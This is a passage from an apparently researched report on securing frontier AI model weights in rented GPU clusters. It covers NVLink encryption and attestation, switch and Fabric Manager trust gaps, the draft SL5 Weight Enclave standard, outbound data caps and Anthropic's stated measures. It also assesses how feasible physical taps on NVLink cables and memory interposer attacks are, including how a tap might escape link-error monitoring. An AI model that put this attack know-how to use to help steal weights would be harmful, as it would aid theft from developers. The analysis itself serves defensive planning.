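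An unencrypted NVLink fabric leaves a gap in this arrangement. If the CPU encrypts its memory, the connection from CPU to GPU carries only encrypted data, and the GPU blocks outsiders from its memory, then the easiest place to read the model is the copper links at the back of the rack, which the landlord's technicians maintain.

### How the customer checks the machine

Before two chips encrypt anything, the customer needs to know that both are genuine. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) intercepted messages between an H100 and NVIDIA's software to work out how the GPU proves its identity. NVIDIA fuses a secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. At start-up, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. A GPU with altered firmware would produce a different signing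 key.

The customer also needs a way to release the model's decryption key only to machines that pass. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard for this in September 2026, which Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes. Together with Gu and colleagues' account of the GPU's part, the process runs roughly as follows:

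1. The rented machine asks the customer's key service for a challenge, a number that works only once.
2. The CPU and GPU produce signed reports of their firmware and settings. The reports are tied to the challenge, so an attacker cannot reuse old ones.
3. The key service checks the signatures, confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with known good values. An H100 report has room for 64 of them.
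4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key so that only the program it has just checked can open it.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. But its public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. A developer would still have to test the exchange on the machines it plans to rent.

The customer must still trust NVIDIA, which issues the certificates, publishes the known-good values and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. A valid signature also does not rule out that an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing hardware.

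### How the chips encrypt a transfer

NVIDIA has mainly explained how it encrypts the connection between CPU and GPU. It has published much less about encryption on NVLink, where the same methods probably apply but the details may differ.

The two ends first have to agree on a secret while an eavesdropper may be listening. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the driver on the CPU and the firmware on the GPU use a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In its simplest form, both sides know a prime number p and a base g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The GPU picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side can now calculate

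gᵃᵇ mod p.

With p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3, the driver sends 4, the GPU sends 10, and both arrive at 18. A listener who sees the 4 and the 10 could easily find the secrets in this example, but not with the much larger numbers in real systems. The GPU signs a record of the exchange to stop an impostor from sitting in the middle and agreeing on a different secret with each side.

The two sides then derive separate keys for different purposes and directions. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100. The GPU destroys its keys when it resets, so the next customer cannot use them.

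To encrypt a message M, the sender combines a key K with a number called an initialisation vector, or IV, to produce a stream of apparently random bits, S(K, IV). The encrypted message is

C = M ⊕ S(K, IV),

where ⊕ means flipping each bit of M wherever the stream has a 1. The receiver makes the same stream and flips the bits back. The IV has to change every time. If the sender used the same key and IV twice, an eavesdropper could combine the two encrypted messages and the stream would cancel out:

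C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

This would often reveal much about both messages. NVIDIA's method, AES-GCM, also attaches an authentication tag, a check value that depends on the key, the IV and the encrypted message. If someone alters the message in transit, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects it.

The same tag stops replays, because the receiver gets the IV from its own count of messages rather than from the message itself. If an attacker records the seventh message and resends it when the receiver expects the twelfth, the receiver checks it with the twelfth IV and the tag fails.

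The GPU decrypts the data into a protected region of its memory because it can compute only on unencrypted data. A hardware firewall keeps the host out of this region, but the memory is not encrypted. NVIDIA's confidential modes also disable a debugging port and, in normal use, the GPU's performance counters. Disabling the counters would remove one of the two sources of leakage described in *NVBleed*, though a spy could still time its own transfers.

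Gu and colleagues sketch how this could extend to several GPUs. Each pair of GPUs would share keys. The sender would put encrypted data in a small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiver would copy and decrypt it into its own protected region. This is only a proposal, because their H100 server could not run confidential computing on more than one GPU at the time. Blackwell may instead encrypt the data in the NVLink hardware itself.

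### Whether the switches can read the data

Traffic between two GPUs passes through a switch chip, and NVIDIA does not appear to have said publicly whether that chip can read encrypted traffic. The switch could not read it under GPU-to-GPU encryption, where only the sender and receiver have the key. It could under hop-by-hop encryption, where each GPU shares a key with the switch, which decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next cable.

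| | GPU-to-GPU | Hop-by-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of chips that share keys, with 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips | 72 × 71 ÷ 2 = 2,556 | 72 × 18 = 1,296 |
| Tap on a cable | Reads nothing useful | Reads nothing useful |
| Tampered switch | Can block or delay traffic | Can also read and change it |
| Adding numbers in the switch | Does not work | Works |

The last row matters because of SHARP, the feature that lets switches add up numbers from many GPUs. Suppose one GPU sends 3 and another sends 5, so the correct sum is 8. If their streams turn these numbers into 6 and 9, a switch that cannot decrypt them would add them to get 15. Applying the first GPU's stream to 15 gives 10, and applying the second's gives 3. The tag would also be wrong.

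If NVIDIA encrypts from GPU to GPU, an operator has to give up SHARP, which adds the GPUs' data in the switches, or let the switches decrypt that data. Without SHARP, the GPUs do the additions themselves and have to send more traffic. If the switches can decrypt, a tampered switch tray remains a serious threat, and the customer needs evidence about the switches as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA could also combine the two designs, with switches that can read only the data they have to add.

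The available statements do not establish whether traffic stays encrypted through the switches. Corvex (2026), an AI cloud company, announced that it had validated "encrypted GPU-to-GPU communication" across NVLink and NVSwitch on B200 servers. That sounds like encryption from one GPU to the other, but a company could reasonably describe a hop-by-hop system in the same words. A buyer could learn more by checking whether SHARP still works with encryption turned on. If it does, the switches can read at least some of the traffic.

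### From eight GPUs to a whole rack

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* confirms that NVLink encryption on Blackwell covers up to eight GPUs in an HGX B200 or B300. Corvex's March 2026 announcement concerned a production system, so by then the B200's encryption was no longer just a topic on developer forums.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports the most detailed outside test, a set of experiments on an eight-GPU B300 server. Yin and Wang both work at Phala, which offers confidential computing services. On Hopper, a customer who wanted several confidential GPUs had to take all eight. On the B300, the provider can divide the server into partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs, each with its own confidential virtual machine.

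Yin and Wang ran two customers at once with two GPUs each. Each virtual machine could see only its own two GPUs, which could copy data to each other over NVLink. Virtual machines for two customers with four GPUs each also started successfully, but software problems kept the researchers from running full workloads on four or eight GPUs. They learned from the GPU driver's status report that NVLink encryption was on. This is good evidence that the mode exists and runs, but a recording of traffic on the link would be stronger.

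Eight GPUs are not enough for the largest jobs. Eight B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. That is plenty to run a model with a trillion one-byte weights, but probably too little to train it, because training takes several times more. Larger jobs have to send data between servers over the scale-out network, where NVLink encryption does not apply.

For bigger models, NVIDIA offers the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it presents as protected across the whole rack. NVIDIA says racks are now running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. These deployments do not show that customers can turn on the encryption. In October 2026 CoreWeave said only that it "intends" to extend confidential computing across the NVLink fabric, starting with selected bare-metal machines. It named one system, the HGX Rubin NVL8, an eight-GPU server that it expected to offer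 by the end of the year.

Encrypting an entire rack would protect only one part of a training cluster. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that its design for confidential containers does not cover flaws in the customer's software, attacks on availability, or the security of networks and storage outside the protected environment. A developer that saves its weights to badly protected storage gains little from encrypting the cables between its GPUs.

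### What Confidential Bare Metal changes

The confidential modes on HGX servers protect virtual machines, but large AI developers often rent bare-metal machines. NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal for them on 21 October 2026. The product is meant for frontier developers that run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres and want to manage their own software, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch.

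The main change is in whom the customer has to trust. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that customers operate and verify the environment themselves, which keeps the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary". The provider's administrators and host software should then be unable to read the model. The customer still has to trust the chip makers and its own administrators, who now control everything above the hardware. The provider also takes on some risk, because it cannot inspect the software the customer runs.

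At the launch, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, giving them a mode that its earlier documents did not describe. This mode presumably works only on bare metal, given the limits of the Grace CPU. Google Cloud is adding support on its GB300 machines. NVIDIA also added two eight-GPU Rubin systems, the HGX Rubin NVL8 and DGX Rubin NVL8.

NVIDIA does not appear to have said that Confidential Bare Metal encrypts NVLink on Grace Blackwell. The launch report mentions protection for models and data in memory and while programs run. NVIDIA's product page describes rack-scale protection across NVLink only for Vera Rubin, and its July 2026 account of NVLink encryption on Blackwell names only the two HGX servers. Unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise, operators should keep treating the fabric in GB200 and GB300 racks as unencrypted.

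If the fabric is unencrypted, Confidential Bare Metal has the same weakness on these racks as Protected PCIe has on Hopper. It would remove the need to trust the provider's software but not the need to trust its technicians, who could still tap a cable.

### How much of the design outsiders can check

Customers who trust the hardware instead of the company they rent from need to know how that hardware works. Gu and colleagues found that much of NVIDIA's design is undocumented. NVIDIA has published overviews and some source code, but the firmware inside the GPU is closed, and the researchers had to fill gaps from patents. In one case, an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents named different GPU processors as responsible for attestation.

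The researchers also looked for information that the H100's confidential mode leaves exposed. Their program read four bytes at a time through the whole 16-megabyte window that gives the host access to the GPU's control registers. With the mode on, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero, which suggests that the firewall works. But 1,042 locations returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published what most registers do.

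Their other findings concern the traffic between CPU and GPU:

- The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the surrounding information readable. An attacker who controls the host could watch the flow of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or skip some of them.
- The time a large memory transfer takes can reveal its size.
- The signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory is unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with it.

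None of these flaws exposed a model's weights, but they show how hard it is to add encryption to a large body of older software, since each data path needs its own protection. The researchers could determine least about the path that carries most of a model, because the NVIDIA CUDA software that manages it is closed-source. They expect it to encrypt the weights but could not confirm this.

The study covered one H100 at a time and did not test NVLink encryption, so its specific findings may not apply to Blackwell or Rubin. It still weakens the claim that a customer can verify everything, because attestation can show that a GPU runs NVIDIA-approved firmware but not that the firmware is free of mistakes.

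Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team. NVIDIA does not appear to have responded publicly. Newer drivers sign commands for erasing memory with a separate key instead of reusing one from another task, as older drivers did, but the researchers do not say whether their work led to this change.

### The gap in attesting the fabric

Yin and Wang found a more direct problem for NVLink. On a shared B300 server, the provider keeps control of the switches, whereas in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode the customer's virtual machine controls them. The provider's Fabric Manager software sets up the partition before the customer's virtual machine starts, and the customer has to accept the result.

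The customer can verify its CPU environment and GPUs, and can see whether the fabric is healthy and how its own GPUs are connected. But it cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager the provider runs, how the provider has configured it, or the routing tables the switches use to direct traffic. Someone who controlled the provider's host could in principle change those tables while every GPU still passed attestation.

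The harm a malicious Fabric Manager could do depends on whether the switches can decrypt traffic. If only the GPUs have the keys, the attacker could misroute, block or delay traffic and study its patterns, but could not read the data, including the model. If the switches can decrypt, the attacker might be able to send readable data to its own machine. The customer would also want to know how its GPUs choose which other GPUs to share keys with, because encryption would not help if a malicious Fabric Manager could add a GPU to that group.

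NVIDIA says that attestation normally happens once, when a workload starts. That is reasonable for a GPU's firmware, which the hardware protects from changes until the next reset. But the provider changes routing tables whenever it creates or removes a partition, so a single check at the start would miss a later change, even if it covered the switches.

Yin and Wang's test with two customers showed that the partitions kept customers apart when an honest operator had set them up. This does not remove the concern, because attestation is supposed to protect a customer from a dishonest operator. A customer who rented all eight GPUs would keep other customers off the fabric, but the provider would still program the switches.

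The researchers suggest running Fabric Manager in its own protected virtual machine, so customers can attest it, and having the system sign its routing tables. Until then, they want providers to tell customers that the fabric depends on software customers cannot check. NVIDIA does not appear to have responded to this finding either.

It is also unclear whether the newer products close the gap. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin rack as a single security domain, which suggests the domain includes the switches, but to confirm this a customer would need to see the switches' firmware and routing in the attestation evidence. With Confidential Bare Metal, a developer that rents a whole rack might be able to run the fabric controller itself. The developer should ask the provider about this before signing, because a provider that keeps the controller also controls where the traffic goes.

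## The view that a frontier cluster needs both

Encrypting NVLink does not protect a model from someone who probes a GPU, because the GPU has to decrypt data to use it. If the links are unencrypted, a technician who is allowed to open the locked rack can tap a cable. A developer that expects a state to try both routes therefore has reason to encrypt the links and guard the hardware. The draft SL5 standard requires both for the machines that hold the most important models.

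### Who wrote the draft and what it assumes

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that belongs to the Institute for Security and Technology. The group had about 40 members when its co-lead described it in a conference talk (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). By the time of the draft, its technical track alone had 100 members, including engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators.

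The draft thanks Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Dane Stuckey of OpenAI, both senior security executives, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency. It notes that being named does not imply endorsement of everything in the document. The acknowledgments therefore show who gave advice but do not show that any company has agreed to follow the standard.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker who matches RAND's OC5, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research, since a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage its models. The draft therefore covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy.

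The Task Force wants companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It is not asking them to operate at SL5 today. Version 0.1 covers only measures that need early planning, because secure buildings and new chips take years. It is written as additions to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and later versions will cover the remaining measures.

### Inside a Weight Enclave

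The draft describes a private network that may link several sites but has no connection to the outside world. The network contains isolated areas, called Weight Enclaves, for the machines that work directly with the weights of the most important models. Training, fine-tuning, running the models and studying their internal workings take place in these enclaves.

Each enclave must fit in one facility. A developer can have several enclaves but may not network them together, and must move large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. If an AI model designs its own research experiments, those experiments run elsewhere on the private network, in confined environments with few privileges.

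The draft requires accelerators, meaning GPUs and similar AI chips, to encrypt all data they send one another inside an enclave and to detect any changes to it. This requirement covers links such as NVLink and its rival UALink. A rack with an unencrypted fabric would fail it no matter how well the developer guarded the rack. The accelerators must also verify one another's identity before they exchange data, without relying on the host computers to vouch for them.

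A separate rule protects data from a compromised host. Data must reach the accelerator already encrypted. The accelerator then blocks the host from the relevant part of its own memory, decrypts the data, processes it, and encrypts the results before restoring the host's access.

The draft also requires shielded racks in a hall built to an adapted version of the government's rules for secure facilities. Accelerators need tamper protection wherever they hold readable data, and might erase that data if they detect an attack. The draft applies this rule to accelerators, but the same reasoning would extend to NVSwitch chips if they decrypt traffic to add up numbers.

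### How the layers support one another

The argument for layering is that each control leaves gaps that others can fill. The table applies it to five attacks on an enclave.

| Attack | Encrypted links | Physical protection | Cap on outbound data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap on an NVLink cable | Makes the recording useless | Delays the attacker and may reveal the tap | No effect if someone carries the recording out |
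| Probe on a GPU or its memory | No effect | Main defence, together with tamper protection in the chip | No effect if someone carries the recording out |
| Hijacked machine that sends weights out over the network | No effect | No effect | Slows the theft |
| GPU altered before delivery | No effect, because the GPU holds the keys | Helps only if an inspector finds the change | Slows theft over the network |
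| Damage to cables or power | No effect | Main defence | No effect |

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of installing a tap unnoticed and a 10% chance of defeating the encryption. If the two are independent, the chance of reading the traffic is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, a tenth of what it would be without encryption.

But a GPU altered before delivery defeats both layers at once. If the attacker also has a 3% chance of planting one, the total becomes

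0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 7.9%.

More than a third of the remaining risk comes from the altered GPU, and neither thicker walls nor stronger encryption would reduce it much. The draft therefore emphasizes suppliers and inspections.

### What NVIDIA says about physical attacks

Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial threat models, the lists of attacks that products are designed to resist, exclude physical attacks. One of the two NVIDIA documents they cite, the August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, does not fully support this. It includes "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on PCIe connections and on the CPU's memory, and excludes only sophisticated physical attacks, along with denial of service.

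The white paper does not define the boundary between basic and sophisticated attacks, and its examples do not mention NVLink. Blackwell's multi-GPU mode encrypts NVLink, so it should defeat a simple tap on the link, while Hopper's Protected PCIe mode would not. Opening a GPU of either generation to probe its circuits would presumably count as a sophisticated attack.

The draft's statement is therefore too broad, but its conclusion still holds because an attacker with $1 billion would use more than basic methods. Nertney and Mandakolathur themselves treat restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as part of a trustworthy system that confidential computing adds to.

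The draft identifies two further gaps in current products. Blackwell depends on the CPU's protected environment to isolate GPU memory and verify code, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to do both itself. Current products also do not prevent composition attacks, in which a compromised host combines individually permitted operations to leak data. For example, a host allowed to copy a block of memory and to export a result could use the two operations in sequence to export weights.

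Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. The first is used in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. The second is for developers to merge many small operations into larger programs and check that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This would not require the chip maker's help but could complicate the software.

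### How long the outbound cap would hold

Hardware at the edge of a Weight Enclave limits how fast data can leave. If a model has size S and the cap is r, stealing it over the network takes at least

t = S/r.

For a 1-terabyte model and a cap of 1 megabyte per second, this is 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. The calculation assumes that the attacker uses the whole allowance without interruption and cannot shrink the model. Storing each weight in half as many bits would cut the time to 5.8 days, as would stealing half the model from each of two enclaves that both hold it. If legitimate traffic had to fill 90% of the allowance, the theft would take about 116 days.

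A delay of 11.6 days helps only if someone notices the theft. The draft's more ambitious goal is a cap that works even if nobody does. To keep the same model inside for three years, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 10.6 kilobytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 2,600 tokens of text per second for the whole enclave, compared with 250,000 at 1 megabyte per second. The draft lists the right threshold as an open question.

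Developers can make a low cap easier to work with by summarising results inside the enclave or removing a model's reasoning text before its answers leave. The approach relies on the model being much larger than the outputs researchers need. An attacker could copy out a 20-gigabyte model in less than six hours under a cap of 1 megabyte per second.

Training across several sites is harder to reconcile with the cap. A site that had to send 1 terabyte of gradients a day would need a cap of at least 11.6 megabytes per second, which would also let a thief remove the 1-terabyte model in a day. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could instead carry gradients between sites on drives once a day during reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful attempts. They accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

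The cap doesn't protect against a tap on NVLink, because NVLink traffic never crosses the enclave's boundary. One link in a GB300 rack carries up to 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, 50,000 times the cap in this example. A tap on one link could record 55 gigabytes in a single pass of sharded training. Sending that recording out under the cap would take about 15 hours, but a technician could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive.

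### Whether suitable chips will arrive in time

The draft raises the question of whether accelerators that meet its requirements will be available in time. Chip makers have to build in these features before they finish a design, so developers need to negotiate years before they buy. Vera Rubin's rack-wide encryption may satisfy the rule on links, but the draft also requires tamper protection and isolation that does not depend on the CPU.

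A developer that uses several kinds of chip needs every supplier to meet the standard. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Jang reports learning at an October 2025 workshop that Google's own AI chips (TPUs) did not yet support confidential computing. Jang adds that leading AI companies are spreading their work across more kinds of hardware and more clouds.

Some of the equipment RAND recommended for SL5 did not exist when it published its report. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* gives the example of a device that would protect a working AI model the way hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices, protect encryption keys.

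The need may also arise before 2028. Companies on the current path will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The first models that need a Weight Enclave could then exist before the chips to build one. In the meantime, a developer could prepare the halls and impose an outbound cap, because neither depends on new accelerators.

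### What the rules would cost researchers

A researcher who wants to try an idea on a frontier model would have to write the code outside the enclave, have it tested and signed, and wait for the results to come out under the cap. This would be especially awkward for people who study a model's internals, because they need direct access to the weights and often choose each experiment after seeing the results of the last one.

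The draft limits the damage by confining its strictest rules to the enclaves. Researchers can build prototypes more freely on the rest of the private network, using less important models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide some support for this. They expect security at the top two levels to reshape how organisations work, but think the conflict with productivity is worse for research ideas than for weights. Ideas spread through conversations and documents, whereas a company can keep its weights in one place.

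AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety work, predicts that the companies are likely to abandon plans for strong security because of the cost, and says all their safety policies allow this.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to test the effect on productivity, and it planned to use such environments to run models in the near future. Its update does not include a figure for the productivity lost, which would be valuable because both sides of this argument currently rely mostly on judgement.

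### Whether companies can certify themselves

One question in the draft's appendix is whether a company accrediting its own halls provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Doubt is reasonable because the company has a conflict of interest and an ordinary security test cannot reproduce an operation by 1,000 experts.

The physical half of the standard is harder to verify than encryption. An outside assessor could use attestation to check that a machine has link encryption switched on, as long as the chip supports it. Guards, escorts and staff vetting produce no such evidence, so the assessor would have to visit the site, interview people and stage mock break-ins. An independent inspector could do this, but only a government could supply intelligence about particular spies or suppliers.

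### What laboratories say they do

The Institute for Security and Technology says that current best practices at frontier AI organisations fall short of SL5, but it does not rate individual companies. Anthropic has published enough to allow a rough comparison with the draft.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. They follow the same reasoning as the outbound cap. Anthropic expected to tighten the limits until an attacker would struggle to remove a model before someone noticed, and said it might eventually have to move weights to isolated networks.

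These protections aimed lower than SL5. Their scope excluded attacks by nation states and sophisticated insiders, the people most likely to succeed in tapping a rack. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, according to the public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

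Anthropic has also considered confidential computing. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a candidate project from February 2026 to study whether the company could use it throughout a model's development. In April the company announced two other projects instead, one of which led to the isolated prototypes.

| Draft SL5 requirement | Anthropic's public statements |
|---|---|
| Isolated network | Prototypes built by October 2026; isolated environments for running models planned |
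| Cap on outbound data | Preliminary limits in place by May 2025 |
| Only approved code near the weights | Approved-software lists on company devices; extra review and signed changes for sensitive code |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Encryption listed among network protections, with no detail about these links |
| Strong physical protection | Not a focus of the prototypes; data centre security added to its goals in October 2026 |

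Anthropic attributes its new physical security goal to the growth of its own data centres and its use of bare-metal machines. The goal is part of a wider programme due by July 2027. The company withholds some details from the public version of its roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so readers cannot tell from the lack of detail about accelerator links whether it encrypts them.

AI Lab Watch treated Anthropic as an exception among AI companies because Anthropic said it ultimately planned to stop states from stealing its weights. However, AI Lab Watch doubted that Anthropic was on track to do so by 2027. OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the SL5 draft. Their involvement shows interest in the approach, but it does not show how either company protects its clusters.

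## How hard it is to tap a link inside a rack

The perimeter view depends on NVLink being hard to tap, while the case for encryption assumes that a capable attacker will eventually manage it. Encrypting the cables adds little protection in a well-guarded hall if taps are close to impossible, but guarding the hall protects much less than it seems to if a bribed technician could fit a tap during a routine repair.

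NVIDIA's forum reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* listed three obstacles: scarce analysers, the need to modify hardware, and disturbances that a user might notice. The reply qualified them with "I assume", "probably" and "may".

### Whether an attacker could get an analyser

A protocol analyser records the signals on a link and turns them back into readable messages. Companies sell them openly for PCIe. AMD describes one from the test-equipment maker Viavi that handles PCIe 6.0, at 64 gigabits per second per lane. No company appears to sell one for NVLink.

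NVLink is faster than PCIe, which makes an analyser harder to build. The market research firm LightCounting puts Blackwell's NVLink at 200 gigabits per second per lane, about three times the speed of PCIe 6.0. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin uses custom "400G" links. But according to Doubleword's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*, TE and Intel sent 224 gigabits per second over a one-metre copper cable at a 2023 conference. A well-funded laboratory outside NVIDIA could therefore probably capture the signal, although it would still have to decode it.

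Decoding NVLink traffic is difficult because NVIDIA keeps the details of NVLink private. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven families of scale-up fabric and lists NVLink as vendor-controlled, with public documents only for products and programming. Specifications for UALink and several other rivals are public, so an operator that chooses one of them should not count on secrecy to slow an attacker.

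More companies now work with NVLink, too, because NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion programme lets them connect their own processors to the fabric. NVIDIA's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* describes tools that partners can use to monitor and debug the links. Each partner gives a spy another place to look for documents or recruits. But the programme may reveal less than this suggests, because for custom AI chips NVIDIA supplies a chiplet, a small ready-made component that handles NVLink internally and has a standard interface on the other side. A partner could use it without learning how NVLink arranges data on the wire.

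The lack of an analyser would probably deter a crime syndicate with about $1 million and several months, because it could steal a model more cheaply in other ways, such as hacking a compute tray. A state could build an analyser, or steal the information needed to make one, and then use the same design against every rack of that generation. The lack of an analyser would therefore mostly delay a state's first attack.

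### What it takes to reach the wires

NVIDIA's reply concerned Hopper's circuit boards, but in an NVL72 rack an attacker could also target the cable cartridges. The rack has 1,296 NVLink links and, by LightCounting's count, 5,184 copper cables. That is four cables per link, which fits two lanes in each direction. If the link spreads each message across both lanes, as fast links commonly do, the attacker would have to tap two cables to read one direction of one link.

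The rack's design makes the trays easy to remove. *NVIDIA GB200/300* (Norton, 2025) describes blind-mate connections, which join when a technician slides a tray into place. NVIDIA has also contributed its rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. An attacker can therefore study much of the mechanical layout without visiting a data centre.

Adding anything to the wires without breaking the link is much harder. According to Doubleword, ordinary copper reaches about two metres at 100 gigabits per second and one metre at 200. At these speeds, each symbol on the wire usually represents two bits, so a 200-gigabit lane sends 100 billion symbols per second. Each symbol lasts 10 picoseconds, during which a signal moving at 20 centimetres per nanosecond travels 2 millimetres. Even a very short extra connection could therefore produce an echo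 that overlaps the next symbol.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) provides some independent support for the perimeter view. It discusses taps that a country might let inspectors install to check compliance with an AI treaty. It concludes that even with the owner's permission, tapping NVLink "would be very difficult", because someone would have to replace or modify proprietary equipment that carries terabytes per second. It considers network cards and InfiniBand connections easier to tap.

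Inspectors would have a harder task than a thief in some ways. They might need taps on every AI chip, and both countries would have to trust the equipment. They would also need more storage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that one tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive in about 0.1 to 10 seconds. One direction of a single GB300 link would fill the same drive in 20 seconds, and a thief who wanted the weights could stop after one pass of sharded training.

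Later racks may be harder to tamper with. ServeTheHome reports that NVIDIA's Kyber design replaces the cable cartridge with a midplane, a large circuit board between the compute blades and the switches. An attacker would have to alter a board or a blade instead of swapping a cartridge.

The need to modify hardware should stop criminals who have no help inside the building, and many who do. A state could have specialists prepare a tampered part elsewhere, so that an insider would only have to install it in what looks like an ordinary replacement.

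### Whether anyone would notice

A tap weakens or distorts the signal, so it may leave traces in the records the chips keep about each link. NVIDIA's *Link Diagnostic Per Port* lists the faults a switch can report, including a high error rate, poor signal quality, an unplugged cable and too many recoveries from errors. None of the fault codes indicates tampering, so staff would have to infer it from faults that usually have innocent causes.

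The person using the GPUs might not notice a tap. Fast links send extra data that lets the receiver correct errors. Suppose a 400-gigabit-per-second link normally gets one bit in 100 million wrong, or 4,000 per second, and the receiver corrects them all. If a tap made the error rate ten times higher, the receiver might still correct all 40,000, and the job would run at its usual speed. Only someone who watched the error count before correction would see the change.

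When a link fails or starts up, the chips at its two ends retrain by exchanging test signals and adjusting to the wire between them. Fitting a tap to a running link would probably interrupt it and create a record of the retraining. During a repair, however, the links on the affected tray have to restart anyway. Replacing a switch tray gives 144 links new connections at once, so small changes in their error rates would be normal.

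NVIDIA sells a Cable Validation Tool that could help. It shows error rates before and after correction and reports anomalies, and NVIDIA lists both features as available for GB200 racks. According to NVIDIA's release notes, it can also show which cartridge carries each NVLink connection, so staff would know where to look. But its advanced statistics on links that repeatedly drop and recover are available only for InfiniBand and Ethernet.

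Health-monitoring tools exist mainly to keep jobs running. NVIDIA's *NIC Health Monitor*, which covers network cards but not NVLink, ranks faults by whether the current workload will fail. Under a similar rule for NVLink, a tap that caused a few extra correctable errors would get a low priority. To catch taps, an operator would need to record each link's normal behaviour and investigate small, lasting changes.

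False alarms would be the main difficulty in detecting a tap from changes in link error rates. A cluster of 1,400 racks has about 1.8 million NVLink links. If innocent causes noticeably changed the error rate on 0.1% of them each month, staff would have to investigate about 1,800 alarms, with perhaps one real tap among them. They could narrow the search to racks that someone had recently opened. At 375 tray repairs a year, that would be about 31 racks a month, with some 40,000 links and about 40 false alarms. Staff could inspect that many, though the repairs themselves would cause additional false alarms.

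This monitoring would help a renter less, because the provider normally controls the switches and their records. A renter who distrusts the provider cannot rely on the provider to report a tap.

Researchers have developed more direct ways to detect tampering inside a chip package. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a circuit that lets one chip check its neighbours, and the layer that connects them, for alterations. The circuit senses changes in impedance, the opposition to a changing current, and the chip compares the readings with those from a known good package. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on the links in a rack.

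Monitoring could well expose a crude tap, and it makes the attack riskier for anyone who gets only one chance. But a state could practise on its own rack first, and how well monitoring would work against a practised attacker is unknown.

### What happened when researchers tapped memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that each used an interposer on the connection between a server's CPU and its memory. The servers used confidential computing, so the data on that connection was encrypted.

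Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and at British universities developed Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that their $50 device behaved normally at start-up and passed every trust check until they switched it to malicious behavior. A team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue developed the other two attacks. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* covers one, and *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes the other. SGX is an Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

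| Attack | Systems | Equipment cost | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Physical access and high-level control of the server's software | Corrupted or replayed protected memory; on Intel, read and changed it |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Extracted a key used for attestation |
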